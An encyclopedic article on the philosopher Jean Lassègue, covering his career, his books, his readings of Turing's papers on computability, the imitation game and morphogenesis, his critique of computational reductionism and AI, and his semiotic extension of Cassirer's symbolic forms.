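# Jean Lassègue: a French philosopher of Turing, symbolic forms and digital justice

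## Who is Jean Lassègue, and what has his career been?

Jean Lassègue (born in Paris in 1962) is a French philosopher of computing. He holds a research post at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national public research organisation, and has spent much of the past decade at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences. He studies computing, which he calls *le numérique* ("the digital"), as a kind of writing that machines carry out and not only as a set of devices. He began with the British mathematician Alan Turing, moved on to the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer, and since 2018 has written about courts and the law, mostly with the judge Antoine Garapon.

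Lassègue owes much of his audience among lawyers to timing. On 7 October 2016 France passed a law "for a Digital Republic", which provided for the release of court decisions to the public, subject to the privacy of the people in them. Companies could then feed past judgments into software that, they said, would forecast how a court would rule, a practice known as predictive justice. Lawyers disagreed about whether it would help judges or replace them. Garapon and Lassègue's *Justice digitale* came out in April 2018, during this debate. In the preface to Benisty's *Varia autour de Justice digitale* (2021), a volume of responses to the book, the public lawyer Stéphane de La Rosa counts Garapon and Lassègue among the rare authors who know both law and computer science. La Rosa is a sympathetic commentator, since the laboratory he directs at the Université Paris-Est Créteil had held a study day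 on the book in November 2018. But lawyers lacked people who could explain what a program does, and Lassègue had worked on that question for 25 years.

Garapon has given a similar explanation for his choice of co-author. In *Ti faresti giudicare da un algoritmo?*, an interview with Fronza and Caruso (2018), he said that he and Lassègue wanted to approach the digital through the philosophy of knowledge, particularly Cassirer's, rather than through how well the tools perform. He said a jurist needed an epistemologist (a philosopher of scientific knowledge) who was an expert on Turing to do this. In the same year, the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human-rights organisation, scheduled Lassègue to give a half-hour talk titled "What is AI?" and published his curriculum vitae with the programme.

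### Education and posts

Lassègue graduated in philosophy in 1985 and took a master's degree in the subject at the University of Poitiers in 1986. He spent 1986–87 at the Maison française d'Oxford, a French research centre, on a visiting grant. In 1990 he took a second master's degree, in cognitive science, at EHESS. He received his doctorate in philosophy, with a thesis on Turing, from the University of Paris 10-Nanterre in 1994. In 1993 he had already published a chapter on the Turing test and the difference between the sexes.

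The CNRS gave him a permanent post in 1994, the year he received his doctorate. Its researchers do research full time, usually in a laboratory it runs jointly with a university or school. He was a visiting scholar at Berkeley from September to December 1999. In 2010 Paris 4-Sorbonne awarded him the habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate that entitles a scholar to supervise doctoral students. In January 2015 he spent a month in Berlin at the Marc Bloch institute, a Franco-German centre for the social sciences.

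Lassègue was deputy director of the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA) from 2008 to 2010 and its director in 2010–11. CREA was a laboratory for the philosophy of science and the study of cognition at the École polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris. From 2016 he directed a team on linguistics, sociolinguistics and anthropology at the Institut Marcel Mauss, a social-science centre of EHESS and the CNRS. By 2018 he was also an associate researcher at the Institut des hautes études sur la justice, a Paris institute for the study of the courts, where Garapon was secretary general.

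When Lassègue published *Actualité de Turing* (2020) with the mathematician Giuseppe Longo in the cognitive-science journal *Intellectica*, he gave his affiliation as the Centre Georg Simmel, another joint unit of EHESS and the CNRS. The centre's *Tableau des chercheurs* (2021) lists him under philosophy, alongside a theorist of law and several specialists in German history and thought. The title page of Pégny's thesis on the limits of computation, *Sur les limites empiriques du calcul* (2013), lists him on the jury as *chargé de recherche*, the lower of the two permanent CNRS grades. By 2024, a conference programme from Université Paris 8 gives the higher grade, *directeur de recherche*, with "history of computing" as his field. His talk there, "The double curse of the Luddites", came straight after Longo's "The double curse of dimensions". Garapon and Lassègue's *Digital Justice* (2026)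 gives his affiliation only as the CNRS in Paris.

Since 2018, Lassègue has received invitations from both law and philosophy. His article *L'Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde* (2019) appeared in *Les Cahiers de la Justice*, a journal for the judiciary. A cyberjustice project's web page, *Jean Lassègue* (last updated in March 2020), lists him in two of its groups, one on the ethics and politics of AI and the other on decision tools for judges and arbitrators. In December 2025, EUR ArTeC (2025), a French graduate school for the arts and digital technology, published a collective book on AI to which he and Longo contributed.

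### The books

Lassègue has written seven books, the four up to 2016 alone and the three since then with a co-author. His collaborations with Garapon and Longo overlap. Garapon and Lassègue's *Le numérique contre le politique* (2021) is dedicated to Longo, "mathematician and philosopher, learned friend", with whom Lassègue had given a joint paper at the Turing centenary conference of 2012. Lassègue and Longo's own book was originally titled *L'alphabet de l'esprit* ("The alphabet of the mind") in draft, with the subtitle "Critique of digital reason".

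Two of the seven books exist in English. Springer published Lassègue's *Cassirer's Transformation* (2020) in March of that year, and Cambridge University Press (2026) gives October 2026 as the publication date of *Digital Justice*. Its thirteen chapters cover the subject from its epistemology to its ethics. *Justice digitale* appeared earlier in Italian, as Garapon and Lassègue's *La giustizia digitale* (2021).

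| Year | Title | Co-author | Publisher | Later editions and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *Turing* | – | Les Belles Lettres | Reissue 2003; Korean 2003; Portuguese 2017 |
| 2006 | *Turing... et l'informatique fut* ("Turing... and there was computing") | – | Belin | Dutch 2010 |
| 2012 | *Patience camarade, un monde lisible est devant toi !* ("Patience, comrade, a readable world lies before you!") | – | Descartes & Cie | – |
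| 2016 | *Cassirer. Du transcendantal au sémiotique* ("Cassirer: from the transcendental to the semiotic") | – | Vrin | English 2020, *Cassirer's Transformation* (Springer) |
| 2018 | *Justice digitale. Révolution graphique et rupture anthropologique* ("Digital justice: graphic revolution and anthropological break") | Antoine Garapon | Presses universitaires de France | Italian 2021 (il Mulino); English dated October 2026, *Digital Justice* (Cambridge University Press) |
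| 2021 | *Le numérique contre le politique* ("The digital against the political") | Antoine Garapon | Presses universitaires de France | – |
| 2025 | *L'empire numérique* ("The digital empire") | Giuseppe Longo | Presses universitaires de France | – |

### Turing and his three papers

Alan Turing (1912–1954) is the subject of Lassègue's first two books and the source of much of the material in the rest. During the Second World War he worked in secret on the German navy's cipher machine. A British court convicted him in 1952 for a homosexual relationship, and he died two years later. Three of Turing's papers matter most for Lassègue, who had already brought their subjects together in *L'actualité de Turing*, a seminar paper at the École normale supérieure in Paris whose subtitle names inference in thought, calculation and biological forms (Lassègue, 1996).

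The 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem", took up a question from the German mathematician David Hilbert. In his programme, formalism, Hilbert sought to secure mathematics by treating proofs as the manipulation of signs according to rules, regardless of what the signs mean. If proofs work this way, there might be a mechanical procedure that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of logic has a proof. The question of whether such a procedure exists is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Turing suspected that none existed, and to prove it he first had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is.

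Turing started from the human "computer", which in 1936 meant a clerk who did sums. His clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and what the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the current "state of mind". The clerk may do one step at a sitting and leave a note on how to continue. Turing reduced this to a tape of squares, a finite set of symbols, a finite set of states, and a table that fixes, for each pair of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Two states are enough to print 010101... forever: in the first, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to the second; in the second, it writes 1, moves right and goes back to the first. A real number is computable if some such machine can print its binary digits one after another without end. Turing also described a universal machine, which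 reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and does what that machine would do.

The negative result comes from a diagonal argument:

1. Every table can be coded as a whole number, so all the machines form a list.
2. Suppose that some machine could go down the list and pick out exactly those that print digits for ever.
3. With its help one could build a machine that takes the first digit of the first sequence and changes it, then the second digit of the second sequence, and so on.
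4. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. Yet a machine prints it, so it must be on the list.

The contradiction shows that no machine can do the sorting in step 2. Turing then proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. He also showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that has a proof exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A mechanical solution to Hilbert's problem would therefore also determine whether each machine ever prints the symbol, which no machine can do. The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same answer at about the same time using a quite different system, the lambda-calculus. As Longo and Lassègue recount, proofs between 1936 and 1940 established that these systems and others define the same class of functions.

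"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" appeared in 1950 in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. It is played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and exchanges typed messages with them so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The interrogator has to say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to cause a wrong answer, and B tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, though A can claim to be truthful too. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the part of A.

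Later in the paper, Turing restates the game with a digital computer as A and a man as B, and no longer mentions the woman. Most later versions of the "Turing test" simplify the game further, so that a judge only has to tell a human being from a machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. In the rest of the paper, he answers nine objections and proposes building a machine that learns as a child does.

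With "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis" (1952) Turing turned to biology. An early embryo can be nearly uniform, and the puzzle is how it comes to have spots, tentacles or leaves in definite places. Turing imagined two chemical substances, which he called morphogens, that react with each other and diffuse through the tissue. In modern notation, with concentrations u and v:

- ∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u
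- ∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v

Here f and g describe the reactions, and Dᵤ and Dᵥ are the diffusion rates of u and v. Suppose that without diffusion the mixture has a stable balance, to which it returns after any small disturbance. Turing showed that diffusion can make the mixture less uniform, although one would expect the opposite. Near the balance, the constants a and b describe the effects of u and v on the growth of u, and c and d describe their effects on the growth of v. A ripple with wavenumber k (the larger k, the finer the ripple) then grows when (a − Dᵤk²)(d − Dᵥk²) − bc is negative. This can happen only if the two substances diffuse at different speeds. In the typical case, one substance promotes its own production and spreads slowly, while the other suppresses it and spreads fast. Tiny random irregularities then grow into a pattern whose spacing depends on the reaction and diffusion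 rates. Turing worked through the case of a ring of cells and suggested the tentacles of the freshwater polyp *Hydra* as a possible example.

### Ernst Cassirer

Cassirer is the other figure Lassègue keeps returning to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Cassirer (1874-1945)* describes him as the most prominent Neo-Kantian of the twentieth century, and the last. The Neo-Kantians were German philosophers who went back to Immanuel Kant's question of what makes knowledge possible and applied it to the sciences of their day. Cassirer's teacher Hermann Cohen had applied it mainly to mathematics and logic. Cassirer extended it to all of human culture and gave the social sciences as much weight as the natural sciences. His main work, *The Philosophy of Symbolic Forms*, came out in three volumes between 1923 and 1929, on language, myth and scientific knowledge. A symbolic form, in his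 sense, is a way of giving meaning to experience through signs.

Cassirer, who was Jewish, taught in Hamburg until the Nazis came to power in 1933. He then left for England, Sweden and finally the United States, where he died. For the centenary of the first volumes, Aarnes, Lassègue and Meland (2024) edited *A Hundred Years of Symbolic Forms*, an issue of a French journal on the semiotics of cultures. Semiotics is the study of signs and how they come to have meaning.

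## What does he argue about Turing and artificial intelligence?

Lassègue argues mainly that the work of Turing, often called the father of artificial intelligence, does not support computational reductionism, the view that thought, life or law is fundamentally computation. He and Longo accuse people who cite Turing for that view of *captation d'héritage*, a French legal expression for obtaining an inheritance by underhand means. In March 2025 they presented some of the evidence to general readers in *Les Machines intelligentes*, a collection of Turing's texts, most of them previously unpublished in French.

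### Three phases

According to Longo's *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, Lassègue's book *Turing* (1998) divides Turing's intellectual path in two at the 1950 paper. Before that paper, Turing was modelling what a person does when calculating. Lassègue's *The Evolution of Turing's constructivism* (2004) describes the change in terms of form. For the early Turing, a form is a formula, and a mental act is a finite routine that rewriting rules can model. The later Turing asks how forms come into being.

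By 2020 the two parts had become three phases, which Longo and Lassègue call being a machine (1936), being a man/woman/machine (1950) and being a biological form (1952). They mean "being" almost literally, since they think Turing worked by putting himself in the place of whatever he was studying. On their reading, the Turing machine began in 1936 with Turing imagining himself as a clerk who calculates without attending to what the symbols mean. Nobody can check what Turing imagined, but the division into phases doesn't depend on it, because the 1936 paper deals only with discrete symbols, the 1952 paper with continuous quantities, and the 1950 paper discusses both.

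### Refuting formalism from within

Turing's answer to Hilbert in 1936, as Longo and Lassègue paraphrase it, was "You're on!" He took the mechanical calculator seriously and showed what it could not do. Suppose we list all the machines that print 0s and 1s for ever, and that the list begins like this:

| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
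| Machine 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Machine 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal reads 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing every digit gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and we continue the same way down the list. The new sequence differs from machine 1 in the first digit, from machine 2 in the second, and so on. A later machine, say machine 900, may also begin with 1, 0, 1, 0, but the new sequence differs from it in the 900th digit. So no machine computes the function that takes n and returns the nth digit of the new sequence.

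Longo and Lassègue say that this destroys the formalist programme "from within". The argument relies only on the fact that each machine's table of instructions is a finite string and so can be numbered, whatever the symbols mean. "Destroys" is fair if formalism means Hilbert's hope for a complete system and a mechanical test of provability. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But mathematicians still use the formal method itself, and now write proofs as strings for programs such as Lean to check.

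Turing's machines, Church's lambda-calculus and the other systems of the 1930s all define the same class of computable functions. Longo and Lassègue think this agreement is a fact about writing rather than nature, because the systems all turn strings of signs into other strings, in Hilbert's style. They say "mystics" mistake what these systems share for an absolute.

### The 1950 paper

In *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game; a farewell to formalism* (2008), Lassègue reads Turing's paper on the imitation game as work in progress on the notion of form. He denies that it is the "Magna Charta" of "strong AI", the doctrine that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Many readers do take it as the founding text of that doctrine. The usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, also takes the game at face value, as a precise replacement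 for the question of whether machines can think.

In their 2020 article, Longo and Lassègue explain why by pointing to two contradictory theses in Turing's paper: that a discrete model like a computer can describe the mind, and that it can't. For the second, they quote Turing's remark that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". A discrete-state machine moves between sharply separate states, so small errors do not build up. In a neuron, a small error in the information about the size of an incoming impulse can make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one. Turing says something similar about the universe, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether a man dies in an avalanche a year later.

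The quotation is accurate, but it comes from a passage in which Turing answers an objection to his own view. He grants that the nervous system is continuous but replies that the interrogator could not exploit the difference between it and a discrete machine. His example is a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly varying answers when asked for the value of π. A digital computer could pass for it by choosing at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities. So Turing held that a discrete machine could imitate a continuous one well enough for the game, which is consistent with saying that they differ.

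Longo and Lassègue's other argument is about the reader. For the machine to succeed, the interrogator must fail to tell the players apart. The reader has to identify with the interrogator and yet keep in mind who is the man, the woman or the machine, because otherwise there is no game to imagine. They conclude that the reader both can and cannot tell the difference, and they compare this with the undecidable statements of logic. They mean that anyone who follows the game strictly comes upon something it cannot capture, the bodily difference between the sexes. The comparison is weak because the interrogator and the reader know different things, as the characters and the audience do in a play about a disguise. This involves no contradiction of the kind on which Turing's theorem of 1936 rests.

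They also connect the game with Turing's life. A homosexual man in Cold War Britain had reason to hide, and in the game typed messages conceal the player's body. This may be right, but they cite no statement of Turing's to support it, and the public debate about thinking machines offers another explanation. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued against such machines in 1949, had linked gendered behaviour to sex hormones. A game in which a man can pass for a woman through typed words alone is a good reply to Jefferson.

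Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, describes Turing's beliefs quite differently. He collects Turing's statements from December 1945 to late 1952 about what a thinking machine would need. Turing said that the machine would have to learn from experience, and that changes in its program would correspond to changes in a brain's circuits. Gonçalves concludes that Turing was a realist about a "mechanical mindbrain", meaning that Turing thought it exists in the human head and that researchers would find a program to imitate it closely. Lassègue knows this side of Turing, since the publisher's description of his *Turing* mentions the 1945 project to "build a brain".

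The two readings are closer than they look, though. Gonçalves also says Turing regarded the nervous system as continuous, so a digital computer could mimic it without reproducing it. He calls the imitation game a thought experiment and says Turing was "no crass materialist". Turing conceded to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that "my mind as I know it cannot be compared to a machine". In *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?* (2024), Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif find both mechanist and non-mechanist elements across Turing's work.

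Lassègue is right that Turing did not simply equate the mind with a program. But Turing did want to build a thinking machine and expected that someone would. There is too much evidence for this claim to dismiss it as a misreading by later enthusiasts.

### Forms without a program

The 1952 paper is better evidence for Lassègue. It explains chemically how an embryo takes shape, without any list of instructions. In Turing's model, genes matter mostly because they produce enzymes, which affect how fast the reactions go. In the same years, von Neumann was describing chromosomes as something like a program for building the organism. *And the rod starts to swing*, an article on this work, asks why Turing, one of the founders of the notion of a program, did not use the metaphor of a genetic program.

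Longo and Lassègue answer that Turing wanted to show that no such program was needed. They admit that this is partly conjecture, although the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, recalled that Turing disliked Julian Huxley's account of evolution, which centred on chromosomes. They also contrast an imitation, which only has to fool an interrogator, with a model of an embryo, which is meant to explain how the embryo develops and can turn out to be false.

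This is good evidence that Turing did not apply the idea of a program to everything. It is much weaker evidence about his view of the mind, because someone can believe both that embryos need no program and that a program could imitate a brain.

### Is the world made of computation?

Longo and Lassègue infer from this that computation is an interface that gives access only to what is discrete and formal in phenomena. They particularly oppose Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, who has suggested that the universe may work like a Turing machine, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who describes life as "randomly evolving software" and deliberately ignores bodies, metabolism and energy.

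Turing's 1936 theorem proves that some functions are not computable, but it does not settle this dispute because it does not show whether nature computes them. Longo and Lassègue need a further premise about measurement. A computer's state is known exactly, while a physical measurement always gives an interval. In non-linear systems, differences too small to measure can grow until they affect the outcome.

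Their example is the logistic function, which in its best-known chaotic form repeatedly replaces x by 4x(1 − x). A small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average. Fifty doublings multiply it by about 10¹⁵, so a difference in the fifteenth decimal place can grow to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 after about fifty steps. A physical process that followed this rule would be fully determined, but nobody could predict it for long from measurements.

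This shows that a simulation can diverge from the process it simulates, but the process could still be a computation itself. A universe that ran on exact discrete rules could also be unpredictable to inhabitants who measured it only roughly. Wolfram calls processes that can only be predicted by running them "computationally irreducible". Longo and Lassègue object that he never defines the term rigorously for two-dimensional processes, and that irreducibility can disappear when one describes the same system at a coarser scale. These objections weaken his argument but don't prove its conclusion false.

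They also ask whether the constants of physics are computable numbers in Turing's sense. The question matters little for two of their examples, the speed of light and Planck's constant, because the International System of Units defines their values exactly. It is a better question for the fine-structure constant, a pure number close to 1/137. But any interval that a measurement gives, however narrow, contains both computable and non-computable numbers, so measurement can't settle the question. I think it follows at most that "the universe is a computer" is a metaphysical hypothesis, which neither Turing's mathematics nor the success of computers establishes.

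They also make a more practical point about large databases. In the 1920s and 1930s, mathematicians proved that any sufficiently large set of data must contain certain regularities. For instance, if you colour each of the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, three evenly spaced numbers will always have the same colour. Some correlations in a huge database are therefore inevitable and predict nothing. This is a good argument against replacing theory with data, but it doesn't discredit a correlation that keeps holding in new data.

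### The digital as writing

Lassègue, working with Longo, argues that computation is a kind of writing rather than something the world is made of. In their paper for the 2012 Turing centenary conference, they start from a comparison Turing made in passing between mechanism and writing, and argue that to compute is to check strings of characters and replace them with others. For example, a rule that replaces "1+1" with "11" turns "11+111" into "11111". This adds two and three, though the procedure doesn't require knowing what a number is.

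De Glas and Lassègue (2020), in *Turing, from the Paradigm of Formal Writing*, treat computation as a new stage in the history of writing. Longo and Lassègue trace it back to the Greek alphabet. Earlier alphabets recorded only consonants, so readers had to understand a text to supply the vowels. The Greeks wrote the vowels too, so a reader could sound out a text without understanding it. In that sense the alphabet made reading automatic. In the twentieth century, logicians learned to code the rules of formal languages as numbers, which made it possible to automate writing as well.

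The history is attractive, but it uses "alphabetic" in two senses. The Greek alphabet records the sounds of speech, while a Turing machine's alphabet is any finite set of characters, which need not stand for sounds. Turing's own clerk, for example, does arithmetic with numerals. Both kinds of alphabet provide a small stock of separate marks that one can handle without attending to their meaning, and that is enough for the theory of rewriting. Whether computing descends from the Greek alphabet is a separate historical question.

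*L'empire numérique* (March 2025) turns this into a general account. Lassègue and Longo build it on the concepts of writing, computation and the machine. They argue that the digital is above all alphabetic writing, and that computers rewrite it. A program is a string of characters that modifies other strings, which may also be programs. A compiler, for example, rewrites a program from a language that people can read into one that the machine can execute. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, uses a lot of continuous mathematics, including differential equations, but the machine encodes it all as strings of 0s and 1s.

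A computer can process only what someone has encoded. This fact about computers doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it, that "everything is code", from human intelligence to the embryo that supposedly unfolds a program in its DNA. For example, a digital recording encodes a violin's sound as numbers, but that doesn't mean the violin is made of numbers.

The book is a "critique" in Kant's sense, an inquiry into what makes something possible. Kant looked for those conditions in the faculties of the individual mind, while Lassègue and Longo look for them in history and society. They refuse to be simply "for" or "against" digital tools. They wrote the book partly at a distance, on a shared server, and they credit such tools with opening whole libraries to readers and helping with medical diagnosis and climate forecasts. They also point out that mechanisation helped to make slavery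 illegitimate, but that today's machines still depend on badly paid and often invisible workers.

### Emergence and novelty

Lassègue and Longo's chapter on the new AI includes a section on the difference between emergence and the production of novelty. The fullest available version of the argument is by Longo alone, in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, written for the collective volume of December 2025. Lassègue's own chapter, according to the table of contents given by EUR ArTeC, is instead about delegation to machines and the dispossession of the self.

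Longo starts from how a language model produces text, by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it always took the likeliest, the same question would always get the same answer, so its makers add chance, for example by having it choose at random among the k likeliest candidates. Longo considers the result emergent, as a hurricane emerges from air and heat. It can be unpredictable and have a shape nobody has seen before, but he sees nothing creative in it. People find meaning in the text much as they see an elephant in a cloud, and the human-written sentences behind it make this easier.

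Longo argues that novelty comes out of a history and involves meaning and risk. A jazz singer takes a risk when she varies a standard in front of an audience. Astronomers took a larger risk when they described the planets as seen from the Sun, which no data forced them to do. Longo ultimately traces meaning to the action of a living body in space. He says that optimisation over existing text pulls towards the average, a kind of mechanised common sense.

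One weakness is that Longo describes a language model as if it searched a stored collection of sentences. A model computes its probabilities from numerical weights set during training, and it can combine what it has learned in ways not found in any stored sentence. So the way a model produces text doesn't imply that the text must be average.

Longo also claims that every new mathematical proof requires new concepts and structures. Relying on a 2023 paper, he adds that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a statement and derives an absurdity. He says the chains of connections are too long for current methods and perhaps for any possible ones.

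In "The Mathocalypse", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, together with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows a fast method. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

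This is strong evidence against the claim that such systems only produce averages of what people have already written. Longo's first claim about mathematics also works against him, because if every new proof needs new concepts, the AI came up with some, and if it didn't need them, the claim is false. The proof doesn't directly test what he says about proofs by contradiction, but it does count against any general limit that would prevent such systems from finding hard new proofs. The comparison with clouds also fails, at least for mathematics, because an elephant in the clouds is there only for someone who sees it, while Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone sees in it.

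A new proof found by a computer does not contradict Turing's 1936 theorem. The theorem rules out a single machine that decides every case, but it allows a machine to find a particular proof. Any proof that Lean can check is a finite string, so a computer could in principle find it by trying all strings in order, though this would take impractically long. A new proof also does not show that the brain or the universe is a computer.

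Longo can also say that the AI did not understand its construction, because it has no body and no history of its own. But if novelty requires a living body by definition, nothing a machine produces could count as novel, and we can no longer use the distinction to predict what machines can do.

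## What did he take from Ernst Cassirer?

Lassègue took from Cassirer the idea that people build knowledge, and much of social life, out of signs they share in public. Cassirer started from Kant's question of what makes objective knowledge possible for a subject, and came to study how signs produce different kinds of meaning. In his 2016 book on Cassirer, Lassègue traces this change to a crisis in the sciences.

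### From one geometry to many

Kant thought that we perceive things as being in space from the start, rather than learning this from experience, and that the geometry of this space is Euclid's. This explained why geometry seems certain and yet applies to the physical world.

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed consistent geometries other than Euclid's. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° in Euclid's geometry, but on a sphere they add up to more. In radians, the angles of a triangle of area A on a sphere of radius R satisfy α + β + γ = π + A/R². If you go from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the Pole, you trace a triangle with three right angles. The new geometries alone didn't refute Kant, who never said that denying Euclid's axioms was a contradiction. Einstein's general theory of relativity was a bigger problem for him, because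 in that theory matter curves space and time, so physicists have to measure to find out which geometry holds where.

In 1872 the German mathematician Felix Klein had proposed a way to order the geometries, which became known as the Erlangen programme. For Klein, a geometry studies the properties that stay the same under a chosen group of transformations. Sliding, turning or flipping a square changes neither the lengths of its sides nor its angles, and Euclid's geometry studies such properties. If we also allow slanting, the square can become a parallelogram without right angles, but its opposite sides stay parallel. If we allow projection, as when a lamp casts the square's shadow on a tilted wall, the opposite sides may no longer be parallel, though they remain straight. Whether a right angle counts as an objective property therefore depends on which transformations we allow.

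Cassirer concluded from this that, in general, no single framework defines objectivity, but within each one, the objective is what stays constant while other things vary. In Lassègue's words, Cassirer replaced one overarching notion of objectivity with "forms of objectification". Lassègue returned to this "crisis of geometric objectification" in a chapter for Guillaume and Kurts-Wöste's *Faire sens faire science* (2019).

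Cassirer had also changed his idea of what a concept is. On the older, "substantial" view, we form a concept by ignoring the differences between things and keeping only what they have in common. On Cassirer's "functional" view, a concept is a rule that generates its cases. For example, the formula r = ℓ/(1 + e cos θ) gives a circle when e is 0, an ellipse when e is between 0 and 1, a parabola when e is 1 and a hyperbola when e is larger. The formula covers all four curves without leaving out their differences. In a review of Lassègue's book for the *Revista de Humanidades de Valparaíso*, Pérez Fajardo (2022) singles out this view as one of the main peculiarities of Cassirer's Kantianism.

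Another explanation for Cassirer's interest in myth and art is his discovery of the art historian Aby Warburg's library in Hamburg. Lassègue thinks the state of the sciences explains enough. The timing partly supports him, since Cassirer had already outlined the philosophy of symbolic forms in his 1920 book on Einstein, as *Critical idealism as method* points out. But the library might explain why Cassirer then devoted a whole volume to myth, which physics doesn't.

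### Symbolic forms

Cassirer used the example of a wavy line on paper to show how symbolic forms give meaning to experience. One person feels a mood in its rise and fall, another sees an ornament or a religious emblem, and a mathematician sees the graph of a sine function. Each perceives the line as already meaningful, rather than first seeing a bare line and then interpreting it. Cassirer called this presence of meaning in perception itself "symbolic pregnance".

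Lassègue, Rosenthal and Visetti (2009), in *Économie symbolique et phylogenèse du langage*, name myth, language, art, religion, technique and science as Cassirer's symbolic forms. Each has its own aims and standards, so a proof and a prayer succeed or fail in different ways. They also stress that social interaction, even between two people, relies on a third party, such as an ancestor, a totem or an institution, to guarantee their roles, and that people discover what a role involves only once they have taken it on. A wedding, for example, declares a sexual union legitimate, but it also gives the couple an exclusive status and opens up new relations to others.

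In the book, Lassègue separates two terms that Cassirer used interchangeably. "Signification" is the meaning a sign has within one form, and "sense" is what it gains from contact between forms. For example, the converging lines of Renaissance perspective drawing have a signification in geometry, and they gained a sense when painters used them to organise a scene.

### Three operators and a coin

Lassègue says that three operators, or basic operations on signs, are at work across all the symbolic forms: expression, evocation and objectification. Lassègue, Rosenthal and Visetti's history of coined money illustrates all three, although they don't divide it this way.

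In expression, the sign and its meaning are not yet separate, and using the sign is an act. Coinage began in archaic Greece in the sixth century BC, spreading from Asia Minor. Lassègue and colleagues place its ritual origin at the temple of Artemis in Ephesus, where people went during an epidemic, or to ward off a difficult birth, to buy themselves back from danger. The ritual included an estimate of the person's goods, and the coin was a kind of eye that made the estimate. For the worshipper, paying brought about deliverance rather than representing it.

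Evocation carries a meaning into new fields. People soon used coins for payments that had nothing to do with Artemis. They could then put a price on almost any good, and their number systems changed too.

In objectification, people recognise that a sign is arbitrary, yet it still binds them as something objective. Nothing in a coin itself makes it worth a sheep, but no buyer can decide its value alone. The three authors draw on the economists Michel Aglietta and André Orléan, who hold that wealth is whatever other people regard as wealth. Each person therefore has to imitate the others to find out what counts as wealth.

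Cassirer distinguished expression, representation and pure signification, and linked them mainly to myth, language and science respectively. Lassègue breaks this one-to-one link. According to Pérez Fajardo, objectification is the only one of Lassègue's three operators that Cassirer doesn't refer to directly.

### Why there is no closed list

For Lassègue, a symbolic form becomes stable when the three operators settle into a particular relation. He studies four forms as examples:

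- **Myth and ritual.** Expression is strongest here, since the words of a rite do what they say. But rites also spread beyond their first use. Lassègue and colleagues cite the anthropologist Arthur Hocart's theory that people began to wear shoes after a ritual rule had reserved soles for kings, to keep them off the earth.
- **Language.** An apology is an act, a word can move from one subject to another, and any other sound could have served as the word for "dog". All three operators are easy to see.
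- **Scientific knowledge.** Objectification is most explicit here, because modern scientists know that their symbols are conventions. Lassègue maintains that expression is still at work in science, though less visibly.
- **Technology.** Its procedures travel easily from one field to another, as coinage did. Pérez Fajardo notes that Lassègue adds this form to the traditional three, along with some comments on art.

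Because the operators work across all the forms, nobody can draw up a final list of their combinations, and a new practice may develop into a symbolic form of its own. But this makes it hard to say what is *not* a symbolic form. The best test in the 2009 article is whether a practice has relatively independent aims, rules and sanctions, but chess and football would probably pass it.

### Semiotic anthropology

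Lassègue calls his extension of Cassirer semiotic anthropology. *Semiotisk antropologi*, the Swedish Ernst Cassirer Society's announcement of a lecture he gave, defines it as the study of how signs take part in social life and give that life its own stakes. Its question is how a community shapes its signs and comes to recognise them as signs. In *Semiotic anthropology and Cassirer's legacy*, Lassègue (2013) wrote that he would be faithful to the spirit of Cassirer's research and "ignore its letter when I find it restricting".

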